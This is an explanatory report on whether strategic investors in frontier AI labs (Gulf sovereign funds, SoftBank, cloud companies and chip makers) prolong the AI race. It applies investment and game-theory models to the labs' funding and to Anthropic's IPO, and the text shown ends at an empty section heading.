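# Sovereign, strategic and vendor investors in frontier AI, and whether their money prolongs the race

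## Who these investors are and what they want besides returns

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. This takes a great deal of computing power, mostly on specialised chips, and the labs have raised very large sums to pay for it. Some of the money comes from financial investors, who want only the return on their shares or loans. Much of it comes from strategic investors, who also expect other benefits, such as sales of their own products or political standing. Four groups matter most: the sovereign funds of the Gulf states, the Japanese company SoftBank, the cloud companies and the chip makers.

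People disagree about whether this money changes what the labs do. A backer that gains from a lab's spending, regardless of how its shares perform, could keep funding it after ordinary investors lose interest. The labs might then compete longer and faster than their business prospects justify. This question matters to anyone who thinks the labs already move too fast to be careful.

### How a lab pays for its work

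Revenue from customers covers most of the cost at some labs and much less at others. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion and still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It was spending about two dollars for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the same quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. (The revenue figures are not quite comparable, since Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales.)

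The most familiar way to raise the rest is an equity round, in which a lab sells new shares at a price that implies a value for the whole company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, and Anthropic raised $30 billion and then $65 billion before going public in November 2026 (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Labs also borrow. Amazon holds part of its Anthropic investment as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*).

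Suppliers give credit too. Broadcom, which leases chip equipment to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the lab's notes in place of rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash, and that the interest is added to the debt instead of falling due each quarter. Some labs can also turn to a parent company, as Google DeepMind can to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX. Even a rich parent may seek outside funds. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

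Labs need outside money largely because they must secure compute long before they know what customers will pay for the models they train on it. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, more than half of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure and spread over roughly two decades. These commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

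Anthropic, however, was not short of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing documents, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz also expects it to need more compute than it has agreed to buy. So OpenAI needs outside money to cover present losses, while at Anthropic that money mostly backs long-term contracts. If investors withdrew, OpenAI would presumably be affected first.

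### The four groups

A sovereign fund is an investment vehicle that a state owns or directs. The most prominent Gulf investor in frontier AI is MGX of Abu Dhabi, whose founding partners are the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and a Qatari sovereign fund has also backed Anthropic. Besides returns, an oil state may hope for data centres at home and an industry that will outlast oil. It also needs Washington's permission to import the most advanced American chips, and helping to pay for American AI is one way to earn goodwill there. Anthropic's listing came while an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with US firms, according to Fitzgerald (2026),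 in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*. The delegation could have had a political motive, but the timing fits an ordinary investment trip equally well.

SoftBank is harder to classify. It is a listed company, founded by Masayoshi Son, that mostly invests in other technology companies. Its holdings include OpenAI and the chip designer Arm (Kageyama, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, 2026). It has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for about 13% of the company, according to the Chinese financial site 每经网 (*软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*, 2026). SoftBank is plainly investing in large part for a return on those shares, but it could gain in other ways if OpenAI keeps growing. More AI data centres could mean more demand for chips that use Arm's designs. SoftBank is also spending heavily on data centres in the United States, where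 a well-funded lab would be a good tenant. The Russian daily Коммерсантъ gives that spending as one cause of the company's latest quarterly loss (*SoftBank зафиксировал убыток в $7 млрд*, 2026). These gains depend on the same AI boom as the shares do, so they give SoftBank less of a separate reason to invest than a Gulf government might have.

The largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also supply it with compute and resell its Claude models to their own customers. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) adds up the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with them, and notes that Anthropic pays cloud fees on nearly half of its sales. OpenAI's dealings with its investor Microsoft look similar. Close to half of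 OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips, and having a leading lab train on those chips helps promote them. But all three investors sell AI models of their own, and Google loses business when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini.

The last group is chip makers. Nvidia committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic in November 2025. Broadcom's notes are a purer case of vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees a customer who buys its products. The obvious benefit is the profit on chips, though Nvidia earns it indirectly, because Anthropic rents Nvidia's processors from cloud companies. A chip maker also has a defensive reason to invest. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them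 as a single pool. Because it can move work from one supplier to another, Nvidia has some interest in staying on good terms with it.

The labs have their own reasons to prefer such backers over venture funds, which can offer capital but not compute. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes the view that Anthropic needs both from partners such as Amazon and Microsoft.

### A test for whether the motive matters

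An investor's strategic motive may make no difference. If the shares are a good buy, a pension fund would buy them as readily as a chip maker would. Simple notation helps separate the cases where the motive matters from those where it doesn't.

Let I be the cost of the investment. Let R be the present value of the financial return, that is, what the investor expects to get back from the shares or the loan, discounted for time and risk. Let S be the side benefit: the value, also in today's money, that the investor expects from the investment apart from that return. A financial investor pays if

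R ≥ I,

and a strategic investor pays if

R + S ≥ I.

If R is at least as large as I, both pay, and the side benefit is a bonus. If R + S is smaller than I, neither pays. The strategic investor supplies money that return-seekers would have refused only when

R < I ≤ R + S.

Suppose a chip maker can invest $10 billion in a lab and expects to get shares worth $8 billion, plus a side benefit worth $3 billion. It would invest, because it expects to lose $2 billion on the shares but end up $1 billion ahead overall. A pension fund that valued the shares the same way would decline, because it wouldn't get the side benefit.

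The weak point in this calculation is the $3 billion. Suppose the lab will buy $6 billion of chips and half of the price is profit. The chip maker can count in S only the profit on sales that its investment causes. If the lab would have bought all the chips anyway, S is zero, R + S is $8 billion, and the chip maker should decline just as the pension fund did. If the lab would have bought half of them anyway, S is $1.5 billion and the deal still falls short by $500 million. The deal works only if the investment causes at least $4 billion of the $6 billion in sales. The size of a supply contract is therefore a poor guide to S. The hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic has promised its suppliers include the suppliers' costs and whatever Anthropic would have bought from them without any investment.

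A sale can depend on the investment either because the lab couldn't otherwise afford the chips or because it would otherwise have bought them from someone else. In the second case, the chip maker takes business from a competitor, and the sale itself adds nothing to total compute. The lab still benefits, since it has received $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion.

S can also be negative. A cloud company that finances a rival to its own model has to weigh the damage to that model against its cloud profits. If the damage is larger, the company should require a higher return than a pension fund would, and it will be the first to withdraw its money.

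The test applies at a given price. In the example, return-seekers refuse to pay $10 billion for the shares but would have paid $8 billion. The chip maker's contribution may then be only the $2 billion difference. Or the lab could have raised the full $10 billion from return-seekers by selling more shares, at the expense of its existing owners. An investor is marginal if, without it, the round would be smaller, would be on worse terms for the lab, or would not happen. A strategic investor with a large side benefit is not marginal if others are waiting to take its place on the same terms. To show that strategic money prolongs the race, one has to show both that the money was marginal and that the investor cared about more than the return.

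### Why the motive is hard to observe

R is an expectation that nobody can look up, and two investors who want only returns can estimate it very differently. An optimist might expect $12 billion where a sceptic expects $8 billion. A fund that can wait twenty years discounts distant profits less than one that must repay its own investors in ten. If a Gulf fund or SoftBank buys when others will not, it may have a political or commercial purpose, or it may just believe in AI more than they do.

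Later results do not settle the matter. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and put in about $8 billion in instalments. Nolan reports that by April 2026 Amazon valued its stake at about $74 billion. That gain makes it hard to describe the investment as a sacrifice for the sake of cloud sales, but it does not show what Amazon expected in 2023, when the outcome was far from certain. Paper gains are also hard to interpret because other strategic investors may help set the price. Amazon marked up its stake after a round co-led by MGX that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so anyone can now buy them, which makes the market price a better check on R, at least for purchases made from then on.

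Investors' stated motives are weak evidence, because investors can have reasons to claim either a financial or a strategic motive. The United States screens foreign investments for threats to national security, so a state fund has reason to sound commercial there, though at home it may prefer to speak of national development. A chip maker that critics accuse of paying for its own sales will stress the return, while a company whose stake has lost value will call the investment strategic. After the listing, an MGX spokesperson said that investing over several rounds had given the firm an attractive average entry valuation, according to Varghese. This doesn't show that MGX's motives are purely financial, since a sovereign fund with political aims may sincerely care about price too. MGX has another reason to care about price, because the investors in its $49 billion fund have no share in Abu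 Dhabi's political gains. They come from North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf, as Nagraj (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*.

Contracts are better evidence of what these investors want than interviews are. According to Rijo, part of the money Amazon has promised Anthropic depends on units of computing capacity, while Google can make $30 billion of its own commitment depend on revenue targets. A capacity condition suggests a supplier that wants sales. Any investor seeking returns might ask for a revenue condition, although a supplier also likes to know that its customer can pay. Anthropic redacted the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of stock with almost no voting rights, so whatever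 they gain besides returns does not come from outvoting other shareholders.

### What counts as racing

Racing here means that labs spend and release models faster than they otherwise would because their rivals do. Four rough indicators of racing are the labs' spending, the compute they use to train models, the number of serious contenders, and how often they release new models.

None of these measures racing directly, because the definition depends on what a lab would have done without rivals. Spending is the easiest to find, but it is also the easiest to misread. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and a company with that many new customers has to rent more computers whether or not it has close rivals. How it spends may be more informative than the total. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute at short notice, which it says costs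 significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. It paid extra to have the machines sooner, but the published figures do not show how much of the hurry came from waiting customers and how much from competitors.

Training compute is a more direct measure, since it leaves out the cost of serving customers, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. The number of contenders is easy to count and directly relevant to investors like MGX that fund several rivals at once, because a third or fourth lab that would otherwise have dropped out puts pressure on the rest. The pace of releases is also public, though a lab can make it look faster by giving small updates new names.

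Labs' statements about their rivals can help show what the numbers don't measure. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's listing documents describe a plan to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and claim that the business will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that the company will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. If that reading is right, Anthropic's pace depends on what the others do, as the definition requires. That would not show that investors are the cause, since a lab with plenty of revenue could race on its own money, and patient backers could let a lab go slower.

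There are three main views of how strategic money affects the race. The first is that it prolongs the race, because investors who get a side benefit will fund rounds that investors seeking only returns would refuse. The second is that these investors want returns like anyone else, so they invest when the shares look worth the price and will stop when they don't. The third is that these investors will be unable to provide money when the labs most need it, because a slump in AI would drain their own funds at the same time.

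## The view that strategic money keeps the race going

Labs normally have to slow down, merge or leave the field when investors no longer think their shares are worth buying. On this view, strategic backers remove that limit because they get benefits besides the return on their shares, and so have a reason to keep funding the labs. If several labs have such backers, none of those labs is forced out, and each keeps up its pace because the others do.

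Few people have made the whole argument in one place. Its parts are scattered among writers whose main worries are monopoly and financial crashes.

Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, come closest to stating this view in full. They imagine a cloud company that realises its AI data centres will not earn back their cost. It can cut back and lose its place in the market just as business customers are choosing their suppliers, or it can keep spending, win those customers, and count on them being too entrenched to leave. Kshirsagar and Chen expect it to keep spending, because customers who build on a lab's models also buy storage, databases and security from the cloud company behind the lab. Microsoft would gain from that business even if OpenAI itself never became financially viable. They add that circular financing, in which invested money returns to the investor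 as payment for its products, allows more building than deals between unconnected companies would. When Nvidia invests in its customers, for example, they need to raise less money elsewhere.

The paper's numbers are weaker than its reasoning. Kshirsagar and Chen put the industry's revenue shortfall at over $1.5 trillion a year by 2030, but they seem to calculate this by dividing yearly spending by the return that investors require. By that method, investors who require a higher return would need less revenue. Kshirsagar and Chen also expected models to stop improving, which has not happened. Continued progress gives customers more reason to switch suppliers, so a cloud company can rely less on keeping the customers it has. But the company must also keep paying for better models if it wants to keep those customers, which suggests a longer race.

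Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that an ordinary venture investor presses a company to spend less on computing, but that when the investor is also the supplier, "that discipline disappears entirely". This is too strong, because a supplier still loses its stake if the lab fails, and the lab's other shareholders have no reason to like waste. The campaign group AI Now Institute warns more mildly in *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* that circular deals can skew incentives and distort decisions.

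Competition officials have studied the same deals under merger law, to see whether one company has gained control of another. On that basis, regulators in Britain and Germany let Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI stand, Tech Policy Press reports. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Competition in AI infrastructure* (2026) records Helena Perrone of Toulouse Business School, an economist who has advised officials, saying that links between suppliers and their customers can strengthen the incentive to invest. She explained that the investor also collects gains that arise elsewhere in the chain, which are the side benefit S in the test R + S ≥ I. Perrone described this effect as a benefit, but whether the extra investment is welcome depends on whether one wants the labs to go faster.

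### Two labs in a war of attrition

Three older arguments from economics explain how such money could prolong a race. The simplest is the war of attrition, a contest in which two sides pay to stay in, the one that stays longer wins a prize, and neither recovers what it has spent. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974, and economists later used it to study firms in shrinking industries. Let V be the prize, c the cost of staying for another year, and p the chance that the rival quits this year. Another year is worth paying for if

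pV ≥ c.

Money already spent does not appear in the formula, because quitting would not bring it back.

Suppose two labs are competing for a market that will be worth $40 billion to whichever outlasts the other. Competing costs each lab $10 billion a year, and each must commit the year's money before it learns whether the other has quit. Each should stay if it sees at least a 25% chance that the other will quit, since 25% of $40 billion is $10 billion. In equilibrium, each lab has a 25% chance of quitting each year, because neither can then gain by changing its own chance of quitting. The chance that both stay in a given year is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, and they compete for 1.3 years on average.

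Now suppose a chip maker that profits from A's purchases covers $6 billion of A's yearly cost. A pays only $4 billion, so a 10% chance that B will quit is enough to keep A in the contest. Balance returns once B's probability of quitting falls to 10%. A's probability of quitting stays at 25%, because B's costs have not changed. The contest now lasts 2.1 years on average. If another backer does the same for B, both probabilities are 10% and the average rises to 4.3 years.

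Under the formula, a subsidy to A makes B hold out longer, although one would expect a better-funded rival to discourage B. The same game also has an outcome in which B is discouraged. If B is sure that A will never quit, B's best choice is to leave at once and save its $10 billion. Money for one lab can therefore end a race early if it convinces the others that they cannot win. The formula does not determine which outcome will occur, because that depends on what the labs expect of each other. The argument that money prolongs the race is much stronger when the money goes to several rivals, or to the one that was about to drop out. Backers of frontier labs often do spread their money, as MGX and Microsoft have.

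*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies a related model to AI. Two firms improve their technology until they decide to stop, and each advance carries some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. If each finds out only after a long delay, each would rather stop second, and the race becomes a war of attrition. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, neither stops and disaster is certain.

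Fudenberg and Koh leave investors out of their model. A lab whose backers would fund it forever might look to its rivals like a firm that will never stop, which would make them less willing to stop. But the labs in the model are unsure whether their rivals are rational, and a rational lab can stop however much money it has.

Under their rule for when to stop, a backer that profits from training new models has a stronger interest in the race than one that profits from serving customers, though a cloud company does both. With full visibility, the race can go no further than the point where the percentage gain in profit from continuing falls to the level of the risk. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year, and another year of development would add $2 billion to its yearly profit but carry a 15% risk of disaster. The gain is 20%, so the lab continues. Now suppose its cloud partner earns another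 $10 billion a year from running the lab's existing models, and the two companies decide together. They have $20 billion a year to lose, and the same $2 billion is a gain of only 10%, so they should stop. If the partner instead earns its $10 billion only while the lab is training new models, they have more reason to continue, because stopping would end that income.

### Outlasting a rival's investors

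In a war of attrition a lab quits by choice, but it may also have to quit because its investors will not pay for another year. A richer rival can try to bring this about by accepting losses, for instance by selling below cost as ride-hailing companies did, until the lab runs out of money. The economist Lester Telser analysed this tactic in *Cutthroat Competition and the Long Purse* (1966).

*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why investors may not give a poorer company enough cash in advance to survive an attack that everyone can see coming, even though the cash would remove the richer company's reason to attack. Investors find it hard to tell whether managers are using money well, so they threaten to cut off a company that performs badly. The threat discourages managers from misusing money, but it also means rivals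 can get rid of the company by making it perform badly.

A made-up example shows how the threat works. A rival would gain $20 billion if a lab left the market. By cutting its prices, at a cost of $3 billion, the rival can raise the lab's chance of a bad year from 30% to 60%. If the lab's investors always withdraw after a bad year, the price cut raises the chance that the lab will leave by 30 percentage points. That is worth $6 billion to the rival, twice what the cut costs. If the investors withdraw after only 40% of bad years, the cut is worth $2.4 billion, which is less than it costs.

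A chip maker that wants to keep a customer, or a state that wants to keep an ally, may continue to fund a lab after a bad year. That willingness protects the lab even if a bad year never comes, because rivals give up trying to cause one. But Bolton and Scharfstein also point out that this protection gives managers less reason to perform well, because they expect more money whatever happens.

Under the long purse argument, patient backers keep more labs in the race. They also make it pointless to spend heavily just to drive a competitor out, so some of the most aggressive behaviour should disappear. The argument therefore supports the claim that strategic money raises the number of contenders more than the claim that each contender spends more. It also applies more to some labs than to others. Anthropic has a large cash reserve, so a rival would find it hard to make it run out of money, while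 OpenAI still depends on investors to cover its losses and is much more exposed.

### Why a backer pays again

A backer may also keep investing because it has already invested. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed in the 1970s that state-owned firms in socialist economies rarely closed, however much they lost, because their managers could expect the government to cover the losses. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed that a lender who cares only about profit can end up in the same position as the government.

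In their model, a lender cannot tell good projects from slow ones at the start. Suppose every project needs $10 billion. A good one pays off after this first stage. A slow one needs another $10 billion and then returns $15 billion in total, so a lender who knew it was slow would not fund it. But by the time the lender finds out, the first $10 billion is gone. Spending another $10 billion would recover $15 billion, while stopping would recover nothing, so the lender pays. The people behind slow projects can foresee this, so they apply for money they would not have sought if the lender could commit in advance to refuse the second $10 billion.

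So far the lender needs no strategic motive, and a pension fund in the same position would pay too. A side benefit matters when the project turns out worse. If investing another $10 billion would recover only $8 billion, a financial investor would refuse. A supplier that also expects $4 billion of profit from the lab's further purchases would invest, because its total return would be $12 billion. This is the usual test for a strategic investment, applied only to the second payment and treating the first as lost.

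Existing shareholders have a further reason to invest that newcomers lack, because new money that saves a lab also protects the value of the shares they already own. A company with a stake as large as Amazon's in Anthropic might sensibly join a rescue that a new investor would refuse. Observers can easily confuse protecting an old stake with seeking a side benefit, since both lead an investor to pay more than the new shares are worth.

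Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to use lenders too small to pay for the second stage alone. Each must then bring in a new lender and share the proceeds. This gives the original lender less reason to supervise the project closely, so the project is worth less and refinancing may no longer be profitable. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat to stop funding becomes believable. Frontier labs have largely the opposite arrangement, with a few backers rich enough to pay several times over. A stock market listing moves a lab some way towards the remedy by adding thousands of shareholders who could not organise a rescue, but the large backers remain.

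### What the evidence has to settle

All three arguments depend on the backer being marginal. The most direct testimony comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes a leaked message to staff in which he put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and wrote that without it, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". According to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, the message also described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by deepening their ties to the region. Amodei came close to stating the whole view, that the money was marginal, that it paid for staying in the race, and that rivals' access to it was a reason to take it. However, he was defending an unpopular decision and had reason to stress how much the company needed the money. The message also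 dates from July 2025, before most of Anthropic's growth. Private investors have since given the company tens of billions of dollars, and it may no longer need any one of them.

A backer can make the difference by lowering a company's borrowing costs as well as by supplying money. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's stakes may let its customers borrow for data centres at much lower interest rates than they could get alone. A guarantee would do this on a larger scale. In July 2026 Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). In the war of attrition, cheaper borrowing has the same effect as a cash subsidy, because it lowers the cost of staying in for another year.

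The side benefit must also survive a downturn, because that is when financial investors leave. In the refinancing example, the supplier paid again because it expected $4 billion of profit on later sales. If a slump cut that profit to $1 billion, the supplier would expect to get back only $9 billion for the $10 billion it put in, and it would leave too. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Western AI companies depend on share prices, debt markets and each other's commitments, so disappointing demand would reduce their funding just as competition became harder. Kshirsagar and Chen's cloud company is better placed for a slump than a chip maker, because customers who already store their data with it keep paying even if nobody is building new data centres.

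A Gulf state's political gains may depend even less on the AI market. *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026) argues that the funds of Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar have not only invested oil revenue but also widened their governments' options abroad. Javier Capapé, who studies such funds at IE University in Spain, told Reuters that non-market factors now matter more than at any time since the end of the Cold War. Both are describing state investment in general, and a government that wants influence in Washington could still decide that funding a failing lab is a poor way to get it.

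Finally, the lab has to spend the money on competing. Grogan thinks that supplier money encouraged American labs to use more compute than they needed, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported training a leading model for under $6 million. The comparison is unfair because that figure covers only the computing time for the final training run, not the earlier research. Kshirsagar and Chen instead discuss spending on low prices and new customers. That would raise a lab's losses without necessarily bringing the next model any sooner.

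Investors with stakes in several labs may not want them to compete hard. Perrone warned the OECD meeting that a company with shares in rival firms can gain when they compete less, because a customer who leaves one may move to another that the company also has shares in. Such an investor might keep three labs in business and still prefer them to move slowly. Its ability to slow them would depend on its influence over them.

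## The view that these investors want returns like anyone else

Amazon and Google have together put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the IPO price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A gain of that size is reason enough to invest, without any side benefit. On this view, Amazon, Nvidia and MGX invest in labs for the return on the shares. The label "strategic" describes their other business but is a poor guide to how long they will keep paying.

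### What the investors say they want

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until the autumn of 2026, gave both a strategic and a financial reason when an analyst asked how the company chose investments such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He said every investment so far had to do with extending the reach of CUDA, the software platform developers use to program Nvidia's chips. But he also expected the OpenAI stake to bring "extraordinary returns", according to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

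Nvidia is the hardest of these investors to fit into the returns view, because the reasons it gives for investing lean strategic. In its quarterly report to April 2026, Nvidia said it invests to improve its growth opportunities, cultivate its ecosystem and strengthen its competitive position. It did not list a return on the shares among its reasons, and those it did list are side benefits almost by definition. In the annual report before that, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* warned that the company might never see a return on its stakes in private companies. Companies routinely print such warnings, so this one shows little.

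Nvidia's behaviour fits this view somewhat better. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By February 2026 Huang was telling reporters that this was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each round separately (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says*, 2026). An investor that cared only about chip sales would have had less reason to do so. Yet a day earlier, Huang had said that Nvidia's investment in OpenAI's next round might be its largest ever (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet*, 2026).

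MGX talks more like an ordinary fund. Varghese reports that at a review in October 2026, its directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI while both companies were preparing for possible listings. An investor that hopes to sell its stake watches both revenue growth and listing plans. MGX also said that its money would help Anthropic expand its computing capacity and continue its safety research, but this describes Anthropic's plans and doesn't reveal MGX's own aims.

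Mubadala, as a founding partner of MGX, shares in the same bets. State ownership alone does not make such bets political. GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund, also bought Anthropic shares before the listing, at a price many people thought too high. So did the asset manager Baillie Gifford and the venture firm Notable Capital, which have no government backing. All three have made about 15 times their money, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026).

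SoftBank fits this view most easily of the four groups, because most of what it could gain besides the shares depends on the same AI boom.

### What the shares have earned

For Amazon and Google, the results are clearer evidence than anything their executives might say. The table uses Lichtenberg's figures and counts the $10 billion of shares that Google bought alongside the public offering.

| | Money put in | Value at $83 a share | Paper gain | Anthropic's minimum spending on its cloud |
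|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18bn | $161bn | $143bn | $110bn by April 2036 |
| Google | $33bn | $147bn | $114bn | $121bn by July 2033 |

Amazon's gain on its shares is already larger than all the revenue that Anthropic has promised it over ten years, and Amazon must pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of that revenue. If a third of that revenue were profit, the contract would earn Amazon about $37 billion, roughly a quarter of the gain on the shares. Anthropic may spend more than the minimum, and Amazon also collects fees when it resells Claude. Even so, the shares have been worth much more to Amazon so far. The table leaves out convertible notes that would add about $128 billion to Amazon's holding at the offer price if Amazon could convert them all.

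MGX put its unrealised gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion, using the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November 2026, the first day of trading.

These gains change quickly. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares fell to $73.85 the following week, below the offer price, and then closed at $106.45 on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a price of $119.68 for 3 December. As the price rose from $73.85 to $119.68, the value of Amazon's and Google's shares rose from about $274 billion to about $444 billion. Neither company could sell such a large holding without pushing the price down.

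Nvidia's investment gains have been less steady, and they are small beside its main business. Its stakes in other companies brought a net gain of only $1.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*. Two quarters earlier, unrealised gains were about $16 billion. In the October quarter, Nvidia's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of goods sold) was about $87 billion, or 74.8% of its $115.8 billion in revenue. An extra 2% in chip sales would have earned it about as much as its whole portfolio did that quarter.

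A large gain is also weaker evidence of motive than it seems. Suppose a lab's shares have a one in ten chance of rising to eight times what they cost, and otherwise become worthless. Shares bought for $1 billion are then worth $800 million on average, so an investor who accepts those odds should buy them only if it expects at least $200 million in side benefits. A more hopeful investor, who puts the chance at one in two, values the same shares at $4 billion and would buy them for the return alone. If the lab succeeds, both investors hold shares worth $8 billion, so you can't tell from the gain which of them bought for the return. Amazon and Google's sixfold gain is likewise consistent with either motive.

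### The same shares at the same price

Anthropic's public offering allows a better test, because investors with no chips or cloud services to sell could buy at the same time as suppliers. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, nearly all of it for the company. Seven of its suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale.

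Ordinary investors wanted far more shares than they got. Reports put Anthropic's IPO at about six times oversubscribed on 12 November (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources*) and close to seven times four days later (Pereira, 2026, *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer*). These multiples compare orders with the 825 million shares that Anthropic first planned to sell, and the banks later enlarged the offering. Orders had reached nearly $500 billion by the afternoon before pricing, with about $400 billion from institutions (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*).

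Anthropic probably didn't depend on the suppliers' money in this offering. The public offering and the private sale together raised $119.5 billion. If even a quarter of the orders were genuine at $83, ordinary investors could have bought all the shares, including the suppliers'. Without the suppliers, Anthropic could have sold more shares to the public or raised $26 billion less, when it already had about $131 billion on hand.

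The order figure is weak evidence of demand, though. Orders are not binding, and Ehsan explains that fund managers ask for more shares than they want because they expect to receive only part of what they request. He treats the banks' decision to sell more shares at a price above the planned range as stronger evidence. The first day's trading supports him. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows.

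Ordinary investors also seem to have limited the price. Anthropic aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion after earlier talk of $2 trillion, while some analysts suggested $1.1 trillion because technology shares had fallen. If the suppliers had been willing to pay any price, and their money had set the valuation, Anthropic would have had less reason to aim lower.

The suppliers paid the same price for shares that carry no votes and cannot be sold until they are registered. They also agreed to pay the offer price before it was set. A financial investor would normally want a discount for these terms, so the lack of one could point to a side benefit. But the suppliers were guaranteed their shares when many other buyers were not, and any investor would value that in a popular offering. By the first day's close, they were about $4.4 billion ahead.

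Financial investors may buy because strategic investors are there, which is a more serious problem for the returns view. Suppose a lab is worth $8 billion on its own, but $10 billion if everyone expects a rich supplier to help it through a bad year. A pension fund that cares only about returns can then invest at the $10 billion valuation, but its investment still depends on the supplier, even though both paid the same price in the same round. Buyers of Anthropic shares knew that Amazon, Google and Nvidia backed the company, and no order book can show what they would have paid without that backing.

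Strategic investors might also have pushed up the price in earlier private rounds. Alphabet's own valuation provides a rough check. At the end of June 2026, its stakes in unnamed private companies, mostly Anthropic, were worth about $124 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alphabet持有的Anthropic股份价值飙升至约1240亿美元*. At the November offer price, Google's Anthropic shares were worth about $137 billion, excluding those it had just bought. Public buyers therefore seem to have paid at least as much as the private valuation implied. But Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in between that the same price could have been too high in early summer and reasonable by November.

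The market price is not a perfect check either. The public offering covered less than a tenth of Anthropic's shares, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers sets the price for all of them. Anthropic is also due to join the Nasdaq 100, a share index that many funds copy. Those funds will buy the shares without judging what they are worth, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that joining the index could lift the price further.

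### Extra sales as a return

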